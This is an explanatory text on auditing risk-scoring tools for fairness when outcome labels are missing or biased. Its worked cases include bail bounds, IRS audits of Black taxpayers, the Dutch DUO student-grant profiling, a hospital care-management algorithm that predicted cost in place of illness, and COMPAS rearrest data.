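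### Bounds instead of a single figure

An auditor who doesn't trust the curve can report bounds instead. For New York as a whole, the worst-case bounds on mean risk are 0.20 to 0.44 for white defendants and 0.23 to 0.54 for Black defendants. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which group had the higher risk.

The range is much narrower when the judge is lenient. In the contraction example, the lenient judge detained only 100 of 1,000 people. Applied to the people that judge released, the model would have released 160 who committed misconduct. The model's release rate among all defendants who would commit misconduct if released is between 160 / 370 and 160 / 270, or 0.43 to 0.59. If defendants are randomly assigned to judges, this range also applies to the other judges' defendants, apart from sampling error.

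Assumptions about how judges decide can narrow the range further. If the lenient judge's detainees were at least as risky as the people that judge released, at least 30 of the 100 would have committed misconduct, and the upper limit falls to 0.53. If we also assume that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would, the lenient judge's 200 extra releases account for the 90 extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 45%. If the 100 detainees were at least that risky, the upper limit is 0.51. With ranges this narrow, an auditor could tell the direction of a ten-point gap between two groups, which the original ranges were too wide for.

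Judges do not agree this neatly, but an auditor can allow for some disagreement. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) does this with the New York bail data, although it evaluates a quota policy for judges rather than a fairness gap. It limits how often the most lenient tenth of judges and the rest would disagree about the same person. The limit is based on another dataset, in which such pairs of judges disagreed in 3.8% of cases in one direction and 0.6% in the other. The paper also restricts how risky the additional people released under the quota could be, based on judges' legal duty to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Once the limit on disagreement was in place, this second restriction narrowed the estimated range but not the confidence interval around it.

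Bounds can also allow for facts that only the judge saw, if the auditor sets a limit on how far detained and released defendants may differ, as Rambachan and colleagues propose. In the example with the employers, 17% of the released defendants committed misconduct, while 205 of the 450 detained defendants, or 46%, would have. An auditor would have to allow the detained to be at least 2.6 times as risky for the bounds to contain the true value. The auditor can't calculate that multiplier from the records, but can use variation between judges to check whether it is plausible. If more lenient judges release additional people with the same record and about 45% of those additional people commit misconduct, a limit of 1.5 is too low.

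## Tax and benefit checks with random samples

For a tax or benefit agency, the "yes" decision is a check, such as a tax audit or a home visit, and a true label of 1 means that the person broke the rules. The agency normally learns the label only for people it checks, and most of those are people it already suspects. It can also check some people at random, which avoids the extrapolation needed to audit bail decisions, where no judge releases everyone.

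### Why hit rates mislead

Agencies often judge their checks by the hit rate, the share of checks that find a violation. This is another name for precision, so it does not account for violators the agency never checked.

Suppose an agency checks 500 of the 10,000 claimants in each of two groups and finds 200 violators in each, a hit rate of 40% for both. If 500 people in group A and 1,000 in group B are breaking the rules, the agency catches 40% of the violators in A but only 20% of those in B.

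Unequal hit rates can mislead too. Suppose the agency checks everyone whose chance of a violation is above 25%. In group A, everyone above that threshold has a 30% chance. In group B, half of them have a 30% chance and half have a 70% chance. The hit rates will be 30% in A and 50% in B, so the agency would seem to need less evidence to check someone in A, even though it applied the same rule to both groups.

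A random sample supplies the missing labels, because the agency checks everyone in it, suspicious or not. An auditor can then see which of these people the usual rule would have picked and fill in the whole two-by-two table. If the rule picks very few people, the sample will contain hardly any of them. It is then better to take only the base rate from the sample and everything else from the ordinary checks. As with the welfare office, the true positive rate is the hit rate times the share checked, divided by the base rate. The false positive rate has a matching formula:

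false positive rate = (1 − hit rate) × share checked / (1 − base rate)

In the first example, a large random sample would give base rates of about 5% and 10%. From these, the formulas give true positive rates of 0.40 and 0.20, and false positive rates of about 0.03 in both groups.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses random audits by the US tax agency, the IRS, to estimate the share of taxpayers in each income group who understate what they owe. That share rises steadily with income, but in the most recent years the IRS audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest.

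### Race and US tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They got access to the data after a 2021 executive order told federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity, according to Stanford HAI (2023).

In the July 2024 draft, Elzayn and colleagues used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had picked 780,627 for ordinary audits. They added 71,878 audits from the agency's research programme, which selects taxpayers at random and examines almost every line of the return. This programme audits only about 14,000 people a year, so they pooled five years. It also samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others, so they used weights to correct for this.

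The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used these probabilities in two ways. Suppose the IRS audits 20 of 1,000 taxpayers who each have an 80% chance of being Black, and eight of another 1,000 who each have a 20% chance.

- The weighted method counts each person as partly Black and partly non-Black. The Black audit rate is (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8) / 1,000 = 1.76%, and the non-Black rate is 1.04%. The gap is 0.72 percentage points.
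- The straight-line method follows the audit rate as it rises from 0.8% to 2.0% between the two sets of taxpayers. Extended to probabilities of 0 and 1, the line gives rates of 0.4% and 2.4%, a gap of 2 points.

The weighted method underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, because the method gives both the same weight. The line overestimates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with higher probabilities are audited more for some other reason, such as living in a poorer area. If both are true, the real gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found that both conditions held among about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race appears in voter records.

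The weighted method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the line gave 1.71% and 0.36%. Black taxpayers therefore faced 2.9 to 4.7 times the audit rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS did not know anyone's race.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The estimated audit rates under the weighted method were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants. The remaining results are also for EITC claimants and use the same method.

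### People who owed the same amount

A gap in audit rates is a failure of demographic parity, and it could reflect a difference in how much tax people underreport. To test this, Elzayn and colleagues applied the true positive rate formula separately to each range of underreported tax. For Black claimants in a given range, the calculation is:

1. From ordinary audits, take the share of audited Black claimants whose underreporting fell in that range.
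2. Multiply it by the audit rate for all Black claimants.
3. Divide by the share of all Black claimants in that range, which comes from the random audits.

Claimants fell into 11 ranges, one for those who underreported less than $1 and ten for larger amounts. The audit rate in the lowest range is a false positive rate, and the rates in the others are true positive rates for different amounts. The audit rate was higher for Black claimants in every range, so they were more likely to be audited whether or not they had underreported.

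These estimates are less reliable than the overall audit rates. They combine three sets of estimated race probabilities, and there is no proof that the true value still lies between the two methods' estimates. Ordinary audits also examine fewer items than random ones, so they can miss some underreporting. That would distort the comparison if they missed more in one group than in the other.

### How the choice of target changed the gap

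The main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax due. Claimants can also underreport tax by hiding income. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreporting instead, while still auditing 1.45% of claimants.

| Whom the IRS audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
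|---|---|---|
| Current selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on actual amounts are benchmarks, since the IRS can't know those amounts before an audit. Changing the target reverses the gap even when the actual amounts are known, so prediction errors can't fully explain the gap.

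The reversal happens because the two targets identify different errors. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that differences in family structure contribute to this gap, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Credits have a maximum value, but hidden income can be far larger. The claimants who underreported the most tax typically hid business income and were disproportionately non-Black.

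The researchers also trained models to predict only whether a claimant had underreported by at least $100. Compared with predicting the amount, this raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total underreporting, but lowered it when the target was credit overclaims. Choosing between credits and total tax therefore mattered more than choosing between a yes-or-no target and a dollar amount.

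The result of any fairness audit based on error rates depends on which violation counts as a true label of 1. An auditor who uses "overclaimed a credit" as the label accepts the agency's priorities.

Switching to total underreporting would also make audits more expensive. An EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for others, and such returns would rise from 3% to 93% of the total. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits while it trained staff.

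### A flag with a better hit rate and more false alarms

The random audits also let the researchers test a flag that the IRS uses for claimants who may have claimed an ineligible child. The table covers EITC claimants with dependants, and rounding affects the totals.

| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible child, flagged | 7% | 3% |
| Ineligible child, not flagged | 22% | 16% |
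| Eligible child, flagged | 4% | 3% |
| Eligible child, not flagged | 68% | 79% |
| Hit rate | 64% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 24% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% |

This flag has a higher hit rate for Black claimants, which the IRS could cite in its defense. But Black claimants with an eligible child are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. Both error rates differ in a way that leads to more audits of Black claimants, and neither could be measured from the flagged returns alone.

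Elzayn and colleagues could not publish how the flag works, but they found that birth records lacked the father's details for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of other claimants' returns. A father missing from the record may look ineligible to claim his own child. When they left six inputs strongly related to race out of their own simulated model for predicting credit overclaims, the gap in audit rates shrank with little loss of performance.

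### Dutch student grants

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and the agency that pays it, DUO, visits some of them to check that they do. Between 2012 and 2023, officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). DUO first gave every student a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to visit from the scored list.

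In June 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students in a set of 376 court cases had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reported that the education minister ordered DUO to use only random checks until further notice. DUO also commissioned a study from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit.

The resulting report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), used two earlier random samples, in which DUO had found misuse among 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017. DUO's targeted checks had hit rates about ten times as high, 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, and the report calls the profiling effective.

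Even with a hit rate of 38.9%, DUO may have missed most of the misuse. If 3.6% of the 248,650 students with this grant in 2014 were misusing it, there were about 9,000 cases. DUO averaged about 2,250 visits a year, which at that hit rate would have found about 875 cases, or a tenth of the total.

The random samples were more useful for testing the risk profile itself. Some distances from the parents' home, including those under a kilometre, were significantly related to misuse in both samples. Type of education was related to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, and age was not clearly related to it in either year. With only about 14 cases in one sample and 11 in the other, the tests could easily have missed a real relationship, and Algorithm Audit noted that a larger sample might change the result.

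The test matters legally. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that EU law can allow a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Their audit of DUO measured demographic parity, which can reveal the disadvantage without labels, but showing that a criterion is appropriate requires evidence that it predicts misuse.

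The first report had no data on students' origins. Statistics Netherlands later provided group totals covering more than 300,000 students, which appear in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be chosen by staff for a home visit
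- 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

If the last two figures both count visits per grant recipient, a visit to a student with a non-European background was about half as likely to find nothing (3.0 / 6.2 = 0.48). Based on hit rates, DUO would seem to have visited too few of these students, even though the innocent students among them faced more visits.

Algorithm Audit attributes the large amount of misuse found in this group mostly to excessive checking. More checks explain a larger number of cases but not, by themselves, a higher hit rate. The hit rate may have been higher because misuse was actually more common, because staff had better clues about whom to visit, or because inspectors were quicker to conclude that these students were cheating.

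A random sample could have tested the first explanation, but these samples were too small. Statistics Netherlands released figures only for groups of more than 10 people, and splitting 14 cases by origin would leave at least one group below that limit. The addendum concludes that the available data cannot show whether misuse rates differed by background.

In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation, according to Holstege and colleagues. After the addendum, the minister wrote that the bias appeared "even more pronounced than we thought", Erasmus Magazine reported in *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken EU privacy law, according to DataGuidance's legal update *Netherlands*.

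### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before using it. Many agencies don't do this. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam and the French social security agency CNAF had never tested their models for bias.

Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 pieces of information to select benefit applications for further investigation. The city revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system (Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025)). The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says the model first over-flagged migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women.

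Selective labels are one possible reason for the change. The City of Amsterdam says in the Dutch government's algorithm register that it trained the model on historical data. If the labels in that data came from applications that officials had chosen to investigate, the city could equalise error rates among those applicants and still get unequal rates among new ones. The city could have tested the revised model on a random sample of new applications before the pilot.

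### The costs and limits of random checks

Random checks mostly reach people who have done nothing wrong. In DUO's 2014 sample, the checks found no misuse by about 373 of the 387 students. DUO would need about 2,800 random visits to find 100 cases of misuse, compared with about 260 targeted ones. Each check can also be a heavy burden on the person. The IRS's random audits, for example, cover almost the whole return.

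An agency can collect labels through random checks and still run targeted ones. The IRS's random audits make up about 2% of its audits and reach roughly one taxpayer in 10,000 each year. Targeted checks also burden innocent people, and 61% of DUO's in 2014 found no misuse. Random selection at least gives innocent people in every group the same chance of being checked.

A Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as one example (Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*). An agency that used only random checks would treat groups equally, but at DUO's 2014 rates it would find about a tenth as many violations per visit.

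Small samples are easier to fix. DUO would need about 750 randomly chosen students in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misuse rate of 3% from one of 6%, but its two samples had 680 students altogether. It could pool data from several years, as the tax study did, or sample smaller groups more heavily and correct for this with weights.

A larger sample does not correct investigators' mistakes. DUO lost one in four court cases over alleged misuse and sometimes relied on questionable surveys of neighbours, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Contested cases are not typical, so this does not mean that a quarter of all its findings were wrong. But when misuse is rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the findings false. If inspectors wrongly accused 1% of innocent students,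 more than a quarter of the misuse recorded in the 2014 sample would be false.

False findings can also create a difference in measured misuse between groups. Suppose 2.6% of students in each group misuse the grant and inspectors catch them all but also wrongly accuse 1% of innocent students in one group and 3% in the other. A random sample would then show misuse rates of about 3.6% and 5.5%. DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in reports by its external inspectors, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Algorithm Audit found that objections succeeded equally often for students of different backgrounds, but it could not examine the visits themselves.

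The tax data have a similar weakness. When a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter, the IRS generally refuses the credit, although Elzayn and colleagues note that the person may still have been eligible. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If missing replies lead ordinary audits to record more false violations than random audits do, the study understates how often the IRS audits Black claimants who owe nothing.

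An agency can look for investigators' errors by having a second investigator review a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision or the person's name. The sample should include cases where the first investigator found no violation, because otherwise the review can't count missed violations.

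## Medical spending and arrests used in place of the real outcome

Health insurers and courts often have a label for every person, but the label is only a stand-in for the real outcome. Insurers use medical spending in place of illness, and courts use arrests in place of offending. If a stand-in relates to the real outcome differently in different groups, it has label bias, and a tool can pass an audit against it while treating equally ill or equally law-abiding people in different groups differently.

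### A programme for patients with complex needs

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

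The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the current year. Cost was a reasonable choice in several ways, since insurers record it for everyone, sicker patients generally cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Predicting cost was also standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they did it.

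### Fair on cost, unfair on illness

The scores looked fair when measured against cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

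Both results are possible because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The difference is $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist appointments, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, a tool that predicts cost accurately will give Black patients lower scores than it gives equally ill white patients.

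Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor checking demographic parity might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score, but error rates measured against cost can mislead in the same way. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are seriously ill. In group A, 80 of the ill patients incur high costs, compared with 50 in group B, and no other patients do. A tool that predicts high costs perfectly flags exactly these patients. Measured against cost, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. Measured against illness, its true positive rate is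 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Predicting cost more accurately cannot close this gap because the cost predictions are already perfect.

### How many more Black patients a different label would select

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

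This is the study's best-known figure, but no real tool could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used each patient's actual conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the label, and their results give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

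| Label the model predicts | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients accounted for about a quarter less spending but 41% more illness. The middle option, avoidable cost, may suit the programme best if the aim is to save money, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and raises spending on primary care.

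Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted health conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label from cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

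### Checking one stand-in against another

The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in label. A condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients in this study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the real difference at the 97th percentile would be larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests are a useful second check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, though someone still has to order them.

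Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, worked out what a check against a stand-in can reveal about the real outcome. Like Obermeyer and colleagues, they ask whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. The answer depends on how the stand-in arises:

- Some stand-ins are a result of the real outcome and depend on group membership only through it. A blood test that reflects a disease equally well in everyone is an example. If people with the same score have different test results in different groups, their rates of disease must differ too. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy test can hide one.
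- Group membership may also affect the stand-in directly, as access to care affects cost. A tool that looks fair on such a label will usually be unfair on the real outcome.
- A stand-in can also be a cause of the real outcome, as when blood pressure stands in for later heart disease. If group membership affects heart disease only through blood pressure, a tool that is fair on blood pressure is also fair on heart disease. Here it is a difference in the stand-in that is harder to interpret.

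A common remedy for a tool that predicts badly for one group is to train a separate model for each group. In the second case, if the label is cost, this makes the cost predictions more accurate for both groups, which can create new unfairness with respect to illness.

An auditor should therefore test a tool against several stand-ins with different weaknesses. If the tool looks fair on one and unfair on another, as in the hospital study, at least one stand-in is probably biased. To work out which, the auditor also has to know how the hospital produces each record. If the budget allows, a hospital could examine a random sample of patients from each group and measure their health directly.

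### When closing the measured gap makes things worse

Researchers can see the effect of label bias most clearly by starting with correct labels and corrupting them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with models that outline objects in images, and measured how well each outline overlapped the correct one. On a dataset of celebrity faces, increasing the corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect" and warns that trying to close the measured gap could widen the true one.

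*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports similar results from simulations. When the recorded outcome was biased, enforcing any fairness metric that used that outcome failed to remove the real disparities. Enforcing demographic parity, which does not use the outcome, removed them all in one simulation, but only because the simulated error was a constant shift. With a more complicated error, it did not remove them all.

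Biased labels also cause problems in training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small share of a disadvantaged group's labels can widen the gap in true positive rates. Even fairly weak label bias could make it better to leave that group out of the training data than to include it. The harm was greatest in datasets where the other inputs revealed which group a person belonged to, probably because a model can then learn to reproduce the bias without being told anyone's group.

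### Arrests in place of offences

Developers of court risk scores want to predict reoffending but usually train and test their tools on rearrest, which depends on whom police watch as well as what people do. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) note in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that police arrest Black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white people, although surveys find that white people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. For violent crime, limited evidence suggests that uneven policing is not a major factor in who is arrested. Counting only violent arrests may reduce label bias, but it leaves out most offences.

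A sensitivity analysis can show how an audit's results would change if some people had offended without being caught. The auditor assumes some label error, recalculates the metrics, and repeats this with increasing amounts of error until the conclusion changes.

The method assumes that everyone arrested did offend, so the only errors are offenders whom police did not arrest, which Fogliato and colleagues call hidden recidivists. Their main analysis also assumes that the arrest records of Black defendants are complete, so all the hidden recidivists are white. They made this second assumption to simplify the presentation. The limits on each group's error rates don't depend on the other group, so an auditor can allow for hidden recidivists in both.

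Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 people as high-risk. Police later arrest 200 of the flagged people and 100 of the others, so the recorded true positive rate is 200 / 300, or 0.67. If another 100 people offended without being arrested, the real rates depend on how many of those 100 the tool had flagged.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, using arrests | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
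| Real, if the tool flagged none of the 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Real, if it flagged 50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Real, if it flagged all 100 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

If h people offended without arrest and the tool flagged k of them, the formulas for this example are

true positive rate = (200 + k) / (300 + h)

false positive rate = (200 − k) / (700 − h)

The real true positive rate is higher than the recorded one only if the tool flagged more than 67% of the hidden offenders, which is the share it flagged among arrested ones. The real false positive rate is higher than the recorded one only if the tool flagged fewer than 29% of the hidden offenders. An auditor who knows nothing about the hidden offenders can therefore still rule out that both real rates are higher than the recorded ones.

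The extremes in the table are unlikely, because hidden offenders probably have a range of scores. But arrest records cannot rule them out.

### What hidden offending would do to the COMPAS results

Some defenders of COMPAS attributed its unequal error rates to the difference in recorded reoffending, which was 39% among white defendants and 51% among Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues tested this explanation by assuming that the real rates were equal, which would mean that 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

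The recorded true and false positive rates for white defendants were 0.52 and 0.23. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, the actual true positive rate would lie between 0.40 and 0.63, and the actual false positive rate between 0.04 and 0.29. ProPublica's figures for Black defendants, 0.72 and 0.45, are outside these ranges, so both gaps would remain even if the two groups reoffended at equal rates.

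The white false positive rate would move closer to the Black rate only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden offenders, and the white true positive rate would move closer only if it flagged more than 52%, so at least one gap would have been wider than recorded. If COMPAS flagged 40%, both gaps would widen, and precision for white defendants would rise from 0.59 to 0.73, compared with 0.63 for Black defendants. That difference in precision would also contradict the company's defence that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups.

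That defence is fragile. In the arrest data, Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Adding 20 hidden white offenders was enough to make it significant if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10, where the recorded rates already differed most. When the researchers limited the number of hidden offenders at each score to a tenth of the number arrested, 30 were needed.

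These are worst cases. In a second test, which used logistic regression, the score might fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden offenders. At 7%, it could fail whatever scores the hidden offenders had. Police had rearrested 39% of white defendants, so a further 7% would mean that about 15% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

The other dataset covered people whom Pennsylvania's criminal courts sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the state sentencing commission's risk tool, so they built one from the commission's data. Their tool overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders, as the commission had found with its own tool. But police had rearrested 13,552 white offenders, and the discrepancy could disappear if another 1,001, or 6.9% of the combined total, had reoffended without being arrested. In that case, the tool might have been right about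 reoffending, and lowering white offenders' scores to match their arrests would have introduced a bias.

None of this shows that police missed 7% or 15% of white reoffenders. The researchers tried to estimate the share from the COMPAS data, with little success. One method assumes that some type of defendant is certain to reoffend. If the highest predicted chance of rearrest is 85%, police must then miss 15% of offenders. This method gave estimates of 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants. Another method assumes that the recorded characteristics completely determine who reoffends, and it gave about 55% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. Neither assumption is realistic. Surveys that ask people about their own offending are a better source, though people may not answer honestly.

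### Equal label error can still change the gap

Label errors often don't cancel out, even when they are equally common in both groups. Adding a second group to the earlier example shows this. In group A, police arrested 300 people, of whom the tool had flagged 200. In group B, they arrested 150, of whom the tool had flagged 100. The recorded true positive rate is 0.67 in both groups. If each group also has 100 hidden offenders and the tool flagged none of them, the real rates are 200 / 400 = 0.50 in A and 100 / 250 = 0.40 in B. The same number of hidden offenders lowers the rate more in the group with fewer arrests.

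The rates also depend on which hidden offenders the tool flagged. If it had flagged all of those in A and none of those in B, the rates would be 0.75 for A and 0.40 for B.

If every offender has the same chance of arrest, whatever their group or score, the recorded true positive rate is correct, because arrested offenders are a random sample of all offenders. But the recorded false positive rate is still wrong, because it counts offenders who were never arrested as non-offenders, and they are more common in a group with a higher base rate.

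Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another reoffend. The tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. Police arrest half the reoffenders in each group, flagged or not. In the first group, 800 people have no arrest, and the tool flagged 180 of them, 60 who did not reoffend and 120 who did. The recorded false positive rate is therefore 180 / 800, or 0.23. In the second group it is 140 / 900, or 0.16. An audit based on arrests would therefore find a false positive rate 0.07 higher in the group with more reoffending, although the true rate is 0.10 in both.

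Biased arrest data can still be useful for reducing a large gap. Fogliato and colleagues compared two models designed to have equal true positive rates with two that had no fairness constraint. For the unconstrained models, the real error rates could not be equal even if 20% of white defendants were hidden offenders, whichever defendants those were. For the constrained models, the rates could be equal if hidden offenders made up more than about 8% of white defendants. This result is more encouraging than the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, but it shows only that the constrained models could have been fair.

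### Treating the decisions themselves as labels

Some court records contain no outcomes. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, had 1,990 records from Prince William County, Virginia, that included a risk tool's recommendation and whether the judge detained the defendant, but not whether the defendant later missed court or reoffended.

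The researchers treated the recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of that unknown outcome. Their model estimates each defendant's chance of failing to appear or reoffending from four factors: missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and violent arrests. At the same time, it estimates how often the tool and the judges were wrong about defendants of each race. The researchers chose between two mirror-image solutions by assuming that the tool does better than chance.

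According to the model, judges detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white defendants who would neither have missed court nor reoffended. Among defendants who would have missed court or reoffended, the tool recommended detention for 86.0% of Black defendants and 49.3% of white defendants.

These findings are weaker than the estimates from New York bail data, which used real outcomes for released defendants. In the Virginia model, race can affect the recommendation and the decision, but it can affect the outcome only through the four factors. If Black and white defendants with the same values for the four factors differed in risk for another reason, the model would count that difference as an error by the tool or the judge. The factors also overlap with the tool's inputs, so the "true" outcome may partly reflect what the tool already treats as risky. This overlap could help explain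 the estimate that the tool correctly recommended release for 99.6% of low-risk defendants.

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues' approach has an advantage over the sensitivity analysis because it doesn't require them to choose an amount of label error in advance or assume that all errors run in one direction. But their single set of estimates depends on assumptions they cannot test with the records, whereas Fogliato and colleagues report how the answer changes as one assumption varies.

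### Records that are more complete for some groups

Errors in a tool's inputs can create unfairness even when the label is correct. For example, US government agencies can see medical claims for people with public insurance but usually not for those with private insurance. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, call this differential under-reporting. It is hard to spot because nothing in the data is marked as missing. A zero under "mental health treatment" can mean that someone had no treatment or that a private insurer paid for it.

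Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group have had such treatment. The records show 180 of the 200 in the mostly publicly insured group and 60 of the 200 in the mostly privately insured group. An agency that investigates everyone with recorded treatment will investigate 18% of the first group and 6% of the second, although 20% of each group has had treatment.

During training, under-reporting makes the input look less informative than it is, so the model gives it too little weight. When the agency uses the model, under-reporting also gives people with missing records the wrong score. Correcting only the weight can make the results less fair. This happened in some of the experiments by Akpinar and colleagues, probably because the larger weight raised the scores only of people whose treatment was on file.

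In theory, under-reporting can widen or narrow the gap in selection rates, but in the researchers' tests on real data, it usually widened the gap. Standard methods for missing data generally failed because they require information about which values are missing. Methods designed for this problem removed some of the added disparity.

The direction of the bias depends on who keeps the records. Public agencies tend to have more data on poorer people, because poorer people use more public services. Hospitals may have less data on them, because they have less access to care and so may get fewer diagnostic tests. The same person could therefore look high-risk in a welfare agency's records and healthy in a hospital's.

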